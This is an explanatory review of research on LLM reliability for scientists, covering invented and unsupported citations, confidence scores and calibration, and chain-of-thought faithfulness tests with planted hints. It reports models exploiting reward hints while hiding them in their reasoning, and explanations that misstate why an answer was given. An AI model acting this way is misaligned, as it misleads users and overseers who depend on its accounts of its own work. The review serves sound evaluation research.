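Jeong measured how often three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) invented citations and how often they cited real sources that didn't support their claims. The models could search PubMed and nine other biomedical sources. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations were to sources that don't exist. An LLM judge found that 15.9% of the real citations gave no support to the claims they were attached to, 47% gave partial support and only 37% gave full support. A judge from a different model family put the share without support at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts,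 but rechecking 149 citations against the full text gave a similar figure, 16.1%. A small check by non-experts flagged fewer, and no specialists have yet graded the citations, so the true rate is uncertain, though it is still likely to be many times the rate of invented citations.

Web links are less reliable than PubMed numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links cited by ten search-equipped systems. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of links met this definition, depending on the system, though these will have included some real pages that nobody archived. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in "deep research" mode, in which an agent runs many searches and writes a long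 report. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so a long report need not have a high rate of invented links.

In a larger test, 8.2% of 168,021 links from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were dead. In Claude's answers on healthcare, 17.4% were dead. Giving the models a link-checking tool cut confirmed dead links to below 1%, though the tool could not classify 10–20% of links. Newer models have since replaced all three and may well have lower rates.

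A working link can do harm if it stops the reader from checking further. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of deep research agents, warns that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors and create a false sense of trust.

A model with a search tool does not always use it. On one of Jeong's harder question sets, GLM-5.1 answered without calling any tool 65% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4 62% of the time. A chemist who relies on retrieval should check the log to see whether the model searched. Even when the model searches, it can cite only what the search returned, so the answer will omit any paper that the index lacks or that uses another name for the compound.

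### Invented references in published papers

Some of these errors get past authors, reviewers and editors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the excess over the failure rate from before LLMs became common. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 in these four archives contain 146,932 invented references.

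Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so a reviewer who spot-checks three or four will usually miss them. Journals also miss most of them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. In their real references, affected papers also cited prominent authors more than similar papers did. If an LLM suggested those real references too, which is likely but unproven, its influence on who gets cited extends well beyond the references it invented.

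A separate audit in *The Lancet* covered only PubMed Central. It found that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) gives the audit's early 2026 rate as 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 references checked per paper, that is about 0.015% of references, nearly twenty times lower than Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit could verify only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which an invented reference may lack. Both audits found a steep rise in invented references.

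Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told 林 that 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction or retraction, and that review articles had a higher rate of invented references than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). He began the project after a chatbot put a false reference into a commentary he was writing. He studies AI and had checked the references himself, but the journal's editor noticed the false one.

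*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them in 2025. By November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". That is plausible for new papers, because software can easily check whether a reference exists. But that check wouldn't catch real papers cited for claims they don't support.

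### Whether showing the evidence changes behaviour

Many researchers skip even the easy part of the check. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied references in BibTeX, a standard file format, without checking them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier with an interface that shows an answer's claims beside those in its sources.

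PaperTrail uses an LLM to split each source paper into single claims, and attaches as evidence the sentences that most resemble each claim. When a user asks a question, one LLM writes an answer and another splits that answer into claims. The software then selects the source claims relevant to the question, and an LLM pairs them with the claims in the answer. The screen shows paired claims in teal and relevant claims that the answer omitted in red, and a bar shows the share covered. This reveals selective reporting within the papers supplied. But if the software fails to extract a claim from a paper, it can't show that claim as omitted. In a test on 50 biomedical abstracts, the software extracted 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked.

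Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA then edited two LLM-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source links for the other. Average trust in the LLM was 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the links, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). But they changed the drafts by about the same amount with either tool. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the edited texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the links.

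Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. Many said they had too little time, since the instructions suggested 20 minutes per task and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. The study measured how much text people changed, not whether the changes were correct, so deleting one crucial false sentence would barely have affected the score. It also excluded 12 people, some because they had hardly used the system, though people who hardly use it may be common outside a study. A laboratory that wants its members to check sources would probably do better to require a supporting passage for every important claim than to display the passages and rely on people to read them.

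### Looking for fake citations inside the model

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal a false reference without a search. They had nine open-weight models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in batches of 5, 10 or 15. They checked each reference's author, title, venue, year and DOI against the OpenAlex database, and used an LLM with web search for unclear cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of 200 sampled labels.

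In batches of 15 references, even the best model got the authors right in only about 13% and every field right in 8%. Citation style made no difference, but the first two references in a batch were more accurate than the rest. Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, so at least 13% of its references had a DOI marked correct and a title marked wrong. A reader who checked only that the DOI worked would have accepted these references.

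Chen and colleagues then fed Qwen's references back through the model and trained a separate probe on the activations for each field of the reference, such as title or authors. On topics held out from training, the probes separated right from wrong entries with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. A probe trained on one field performed close to chance on the others, at 0.46 to 0.59, so a probe that detects false titles is of little use for detecting false authors. Probes transferred better between fields in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, which suggests that the separation between fields is partly specific to Qwen.

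To find where the signal came from, they turned to neurons, the individual units within a layer. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output as

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the set of weights that carry it into the output, and y is the output of that part of the layer. Out of about 1.77 million neurons, they kept those whose contribution predicted errors in more than 60% of 20 random subsamples and rose when the field was wrong. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron qualified.

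Finally, they changed these neurons while Qwen wrote about 100 new references per condition. For each set of neurons, the table shows the share of correct entries in the field the set was meant to affect.

| Field | No change | Its neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off | Its neurons amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
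| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the neurons improved titles and authors by about six points each, left DOIs almost unchanged and made years and venues worse. With 100 references per condition, a gain of six points is about the size of the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Amplifying the neurons had a much larger effect, and Chen and colleagues treat this as their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. But they never amplified random neurons for comparison, and quadrupling the activity of any 224 neurons might damage a model's recall. The comparison with switching off random neurons is better evidence that the chosen neurons are special, though it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

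### Why a database lookup works better

Looking up a reference is a better check for false references than probing the model's internal signals. Chen and colleagues hope that these signals could detect and reduce false references without outside searches, but they trained their probes on labels from a database and a web search, so the probes can at best reproduce what the lookup would have found. The probes also require access to the model's weights and a separate detector for each field, and they would probably need retraining for each new model.

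Much of the signal may not require access to the model's internals. Naser trained a classifier only on the text of each reference, and it reached an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on models absent from its training data. These figures are close to those of Chen's probes, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

Lookups also make mistakes, especially when software runs them unattended. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, often because of misread PDFs or incomplete records. A person can usually resolve such a flag by opening the record, which also gives the correct authors and year. A probe's warning doesn't come with a record to check. The case for using internal signals is stronger when no database has the answer, such as when the chemist asks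 for a melting point that nobody has published.

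## Measuring how confident a model is in an answer

Suppose the chemist needs melting points for 100 amides that nobody has measured. An LLM will give a value for each. The laboratory could measure all 100, but a confidence score that separated the good predictions from the bad ones would let it start with the doubtful compounds. Four common methods produce such a score without inspecting the model's activations.

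### Four sources of a confidence score

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. For example, a chemist asking for a melting point can add a line to the prompt requesting the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct. This works in any chat window. But the model produces the number in the same way as any other text, so a "90" need not reflect anything about its internal state.

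Self-rated truth, often written P(True), uses a second prompt after the model answers. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and uses the probability of the token "A" as the confidence score. This requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

Token probabilities can also give a score without a follow-up question. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token, so the probability of "C" is the model's confidence in C. A longer answer has one probability per token, and their product is the probability of that exact text. This product shrinks as the text gets longer: 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.995 each give about 0.007, even if every statement is correct. The product also depends on wording, because the probability of one answer is split between different phrasings, such as "187 °C" and "it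 melts at 187 °C". Claim-conditioned probability counts alternative tokens that preserve the meaning as support for the answer, but it still multiplies the results for each token.

Answer agreement compares whole answers. The chemist asks the same question in ten separate conversations, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can vary. If seven of the ten answers are 187 °C, the score is 0.7. The chemist has to decide in advance which answers count as the same (187 and 188 probably should, but 187 and 194 should not). Ten answers also cost ten times as much as one.

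Agreement ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Semantic entropy takes this into account by measuring the spread of repeated answers over distinct meanings. The software groups answers that mean the same thing, calculates the share pᵢ in each group, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

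Semantic entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30. A 7–3 split has the same agreement score as a 7–2–1 split but a lower entropy (0.61 rather than 0.80), because its three minority answers match. Semantic entropy can rank answers from most to least doubtful, but it isn't a probability, so 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

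### Two measures of calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9, for example, 90% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores departs from this. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

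ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 22 are right. The accuracies are 75% and 55%, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. The model in this example gets 67 of 100 answers right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.67, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the chemist decide which compounds to measure first.

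The Brier score also reflects how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.226, slightly worse than the 0.221 it would get by giving 0.67 every time, because its overconfidence raises the score more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones lowers it. If the chemist relabelled the two confidence levels as 0.75 and 0.55, the score would improve to 0.212.

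The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and several of the training methods below depend on it.

### A comparison on 685,000 answers

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of these signals on scientific questions. They gave twelve open-weight models science questions and arithmetic problems, ranging from school exercises to graduate-level questions that are hard to look up. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, 685,000 in all, and computed four scores from the same answers: stated confidence, P(True), claim-conditioned probability and answer agreement.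 They separately tested single-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with up to 20 models, including base models.

Only answer agreement was well calibrated. The stated confidences clustered on a few high values and had no relation to accuracy in models without reasoning training, though OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. Claim-conditioned probability fell close to zero on long answers because it multiplies so many numbers between 0 and 1. Müller and colleagues left out semantic entropy, which they regard as a method for single claims that takes too much computation for long answers. When they tried splitting such answers into claims, they often got tens or hundreds of trivial ones, each needing a separate check.

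The result for answer agreement is encouraging, but on the multiple-choice questions the models judged each of the four options separately, so the ten samples only had to agree on "correct" or "incorrect". A model that rejected every option would have perfect agreement and be right three times out of four. Agreement also tracked accuracy on the arithmetic problems, which had free numerical answers and are closer to the chemist's task. One of the main summary measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if answers with 70% agreement are right 95% of the time. Agreement is therefore a good way to rank answers, but a laboratory should check how often answers with 70% agreement are right on its own questions.

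### How post-training distorts confidence

In the multiple-choice test, many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one option. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. If a model's scores are too high but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a laboratory can correct them, as in the example above. If every score is 0.99, no correction to the scores can separate right answers from wrong ones.

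A simple case shows how training can cause this. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%, and that the model gives A a probability of p. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. Now suppose that reinforcement learning awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The average reward is

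0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. The model earns the most by always choosing A, so training pushes its probabilities towards the extremes.

This can't be the whole explanation, because polarisation varied by developer. Most Mistral models did not show it. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarised, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models compared several options in their reasoning and kept more moderate probabilities. The developers have not published enough about their training for Müller and colleagues to identify the cause. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training on example instructions and answers also generally weakened calibration, especially with narrow datasets and longer training.

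Post-training can also damage the calibration of answer agreement. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 answers per question. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. The paper's explanation is that if a base model favoured an answer 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from that answer would lower its training penalty, so pretraining should already have made the change. This explanation applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer.

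The first part of this argument no longer holds after post-training, and the second no longer holds with chain of thought, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. In the experiments, both post-training and chain of thought often made calibration worse. Preference training left one Mistral model much worse calibrated than either its base version or a version trained only on example answers. Chain of thought made base models underconfident in mathematics, because the most common answer was nearly always right but only slightly more common than the next.

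Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' work, but they tested post-trained models that reasoned at length. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't predict that such models will be calibrated, and their experiments often found that they weren't. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a new model.

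### Where stated confidence does better

Stated confidence looks much better on ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues used to test 15 commercial models (*Confidence Bench*, 2026). It has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recalling single words from well-known books, and facts the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

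The table shows some of the results. I calculated the fourth column, which gives the Brier score each participant would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
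| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Two models beat the volunteer on the Brier score, but by only 0.002, which is less than the variation between a model's own runs. The volunteer had the lowest ECE. The volunteer's confidence scores were also more informative, cutting the Brier score by half compared with a constant forecast, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cut it by 28%. Much of Gemini's good score comes from answering more questions correctly. A test with one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but it does show that stated confidence can be informative.

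Several differences from ConfidenceBench could explain why Müller and colleagues found so little information in models' stated confidence. They tested open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, while the best models on ConfidenceBench were larger commercial systems from 2026. The choice of model matters a lot, since five of the 15 models on ConfidenceBench did worse than someone who guesses at random and always says 25%. ConfidenceBench also mixes calculations that most of the models got right with facts they obviously couldn't know, which makes it fairly easy for a model to vary its confidence appropriately. A hard chemistry question gives fewer clues that the answer is likely to be wrong. Müller and colleagues also looked mainly at whether accuracy rose with confidence, while the Brier score also rewards accuracy itself.

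Research questions proved harder for newer commercial models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test built from published biological data. In a typical item, the model receives the hypothesis that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cancer cell line, along with results from related experiments, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their probabilities were too low, so their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

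The models' low probabilities are partly a result of how Igoe and colleagues designed the test. They balanced it so that half the hypotheses were true, which was not the case in the original data, so low probabilities might be more reasonable in actual research. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse. All the models tested also tended to overreact to new evidence. In the most extreme case, an untrained Qwen3 model changed its probabilities, measured in log-odds, by about eight times as much as the results justified. If a scientist gives a model one more paper and its confidence jumps, the jump may be larger than the evidence justifies.

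### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train models to give better probabilities by including the Brier score in the reward. In a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model that answers with confidence q receives

reward = y − (y − q)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

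RLCR can reduce accuracy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only right answers, on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On science questions, RLCR had a lower ECE than GRPO (0.143 compared with 0.169) but also lower accuracy (65.8% compared with 74.5%). The paper promotes a rival method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

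Zhang and colleagues' method addresses overconfidence caused by self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution or other helpful feedback. The copy's confidence is justified, but the model learns to express the same confidence without that information. After this training, the Qwen3 model averaged 99.6% confidence on tasks that required using software tools, but got only 67.6% of them right. Zhang and colleagues had the model attempt each training question several times and replaced the copy's confidence with the model's own success rate. Average confidence fell to 69.9%, close to the new accuracy of 70.6%. The ECE was still 0.228, because the model was underconfident on some tasks and overconfident on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

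Success rates are often too extreme to be good training targets, because models tend to get a question right every time or never. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had the same problem with a small Gemma model and trivia questions. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right. This left almost no examples of low confidence, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51, close to chance. When Cacioli added the other questions in an exploratory follow-up, the AUROC rose to 0.77, but the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Only 77% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence were right, and its overall accuracy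 fell by 7.5 percentage points.

Igoe and colleagues had more success with biological hypotheses. They trained a Qwen3 model with the Brier score as its reward, and another version that used a similar scoring rule and output a number instead of text. The numerical version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82, better than either commercial model. Better probabilities also helped to choose experiments. When a separate procedure used the trained model's probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative, its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as a commercial model's best choice. Asking the trained model to pick an experiment directly did not produce this gain.

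Training can also change how often a model's answers agree. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards right answers for matching the model's other answers to the same question, and wrong answers for differing from them. If this works on new questions, disagreement among answers becomes a more reliable warning of error, though the user still has to generate several answers to each question.

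### Training a model to abstain

For many purposes, "I don't know" is more useful than a probability. One way to encourage a model to say it is to give one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and c points for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 1. The model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above c. This reverses the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucinations.

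But Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that standard reinforcement learning with these rewards often fails. The model can learn to abstain every time, and once it does, it hardly ever attempts an answer that could earn a higher reward, so it has little opportunity to recover. Their alternative maximises

(1 − c) ln(chance of a right answer) + c ln(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

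If the model always abstains, the first logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which strongly pushes it to start answering again. Small Qwen3 models trained this way were tested on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. In the most cautious setting, the share of wrong answers fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't make the remaining answers reliable. Since 79.1% of the answers were originally wrong, at most 20.9% were right, and at most 17.8% were right after the cautious training. At least a third of the answers the model still gave were therefore wrong. A chemist using a model like this would see far fewer false values, but would still need to check the answers it gives.

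### When repeated answers agree and are wrong

Repeated sampling detects errors that vary between answers but misses errors that the model repeats. Suppose nine of ten answers put an amide's melting point at 187 °C because the model learned the hydrochloride salt's value from a widely copied table. The agreement score is 0.9 and the semantic entropy is only 0.33 nats, yet the value is wrong. The same thing happens if the software retrieves a paper with a misprint and includes it in all ten prompts.

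Such errors are common in some tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that agreement predicted accuracy in all twelve of its comparisons, but only weakly. For two models, including GPT-4.1, about half the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues showing that detectors based on agreement do worse than chance on errors a model repeats consistently, because these errors look more certain than many right answers.

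*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes wrong answers rarer, but also makes two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. A reasoning model may therefore be more accurate overall while its remaining errors are harder to catch by sampling several answers and comparing them.

Checking an answer with another company's model is of limited help, because models from different companies often make the same confident errors. This is probably because they learn from much of the same text. Agreement between models was a better sign for citations, since two models are unlikely to invent the same title independently. Naser found that references named by at least three models nearly always existed. But models can easily agree on a wrong melting point, so the chemist would learn more by getting the value in different ways. For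 example, one model could find a measured value and another could estimate it from similar compounds, with different sources in each prompt.

### From known answers to open questions

Researchers can only measure calibration on questions with known answers, but scientists most need confidence scores for questions without them. A score that is calibrated on the first kind of question may not be calibrated on the second, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both. Suppose 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones have high agreement. If the model gets 70 of 100 well-studied compounds right, 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones have high agreement, so about 90% of the high-agreement answers are right. If it gets only 20 of 100 new compounds right, 16 right answers and 16 wrong ones have high agreement, so only 50% of the high-agreement answers are right.

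A model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones can also decline in subjects it wasn't trained on. When Igoe and colleagues trained their model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. The probabilities may have stayed on scale because of the test's design, since half the hypotheses were true in every area. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on tool use and then tested it on chemistry questions. Its ECE was 0.358, better than the 0.599 after ordinary self-distillation but still far too high for its confidence to be reliable. Further training on chemistry lowered the ECE to 0.126.

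A laboratory can make the test more like its real task by checking the scores against measurements the model can't have seen, such as its own unpublished results or values published after the model's training ended. The chemist could measure 30 of the 100 amides, chosen at random, and compare the results with the model's predictions and agreement scores. Thirty compounds are too few for a precise calibration curve, but they would show whether high agreement goes with accurate values at all. If it doesn't, the chemist has no reason to use the scores to decide which of the other 70 to measure first.

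## Checking a model's reasoning and explanations

The chemist can use a confidence score to decide which predictions to doubt, but not to find out what might be wrong with them. The model's explanation sometimes helps with that. Suppose an LLM predicts that an amide melts at 187 °C, and explains that a close relative melts at 185 °C and an extra methyl group should raise this slightly. The chemist can look up the relative's melting point, and may know of another pair of amides where the extra methyl group lowered the melting point. But the model may have produced "187" in some other way and then written an argument to fit. Whether that matters depends on what the chemist needs the explanation for.

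### Valid arguments and faithful explanations

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. A reader can check this from the text, and can then check the premises against their sources. It is harder to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what caused the model's answer, because the model could have written the same explanation even if something else had caused the answer.

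A proof only needs to be valid, even if it doesn't show how the model found the theorem. The same goes for a derivation, or for code that you can read and test.

Suppose the chemist gives the LLM 20 measurements of one amide's melting point and asks it to remove any unreliable ones. Seventeen are 188 °C and three are 181 °C. The model removes the three low values. Its explanation is that those samples had dried for less than 12 hours, which is sensible because leftover solvent lowers melting points. But the model may have removed the values because they differed from the rest. If so, it would have kept a damp sample that melted at 188 °C, and the chemist has selected data by its result. The average has risen by about one degree, the spread has fallen to zero, and a methods section that gives drying time as the criterion would be false.

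A scientist needs a faithful explanation when it describes a procedure they will report or reuse, such as how the model excluded data, screened papers or ranked candidate drugs. A faithful explanation is useful even when it reveals bad reasoning. For example, if the explanation shows that the model removed values because they looked out of line, a chemist can put them back.

Running the model's rule as code can sometimes avoid this problem. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. The chemist could have the LLM write "drop samples dried for less than 12 hours" as a line of code and apply it to all 20 samples. Because the code removes the samples, the chemist knows what caused each removal. The model could still have chosen 12 hours because that threshold removes the awkward values, so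 the chemist should ask for the rule before showing the model the melting points.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what caused an answer, but they can plant a cause and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
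3. If the answer changes to C, read the reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

(answers that moved to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint) / (all answers that moved to the hinted option)

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that had learned during reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

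Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and eleven other open-weight models, using 498 questions, 198 of them in graduate-level science. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. The rate at which the reasoning showed this ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint also made a large difference.

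| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

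The two hints that models acknowledged least often, an expert's opinion and the model's own earlier answer, are the ones scientists are most likely to give by accident. A chemist gives the first by writing "I'd expect about 190 °C" in a prompt, and the second by asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. It is safer to leave expectations out of the prompt and to ask for a second opinion in a new conversation.

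When a model's reasoning mentions a hint, that is good evidence that the hint had an effect, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it had none. Suppose the hint is an expert's opinion that determines 30% of the model's answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 54% of those cases and in no others. Then about 16% of the answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the opinion still depend on it.

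The exact rates deserve little weight. Young also tried a grading method that searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% when Claude did the grading. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a keyword search counts reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as an independent conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% when Claude graded it, nearly double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model could all have contributed.

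The formula also doesn't correct for chance. Almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer to a hard question, and some of the new answers will match the hint by coincidence. The formula counts the reasoning in those cases as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the model didn't use it.

Young found, by a rough keyword count, that the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Many commercial services show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so the explanation a scientist sees may omit an influence that appeared in the full reasoning.

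Models may acknowledge helpful hints even less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If this also happens outside puzzles, a model could take a correct value from a chemist's notes and present it as its own calculation, and the chemist might then count it as independent confirmation.

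### When a model no longer needs to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning is most informative when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. If a calculation is too long to complete in one pass through the model's layers, the model has to write down intermediate results. The written steps may have played no part in an answer the model could have given straight away.

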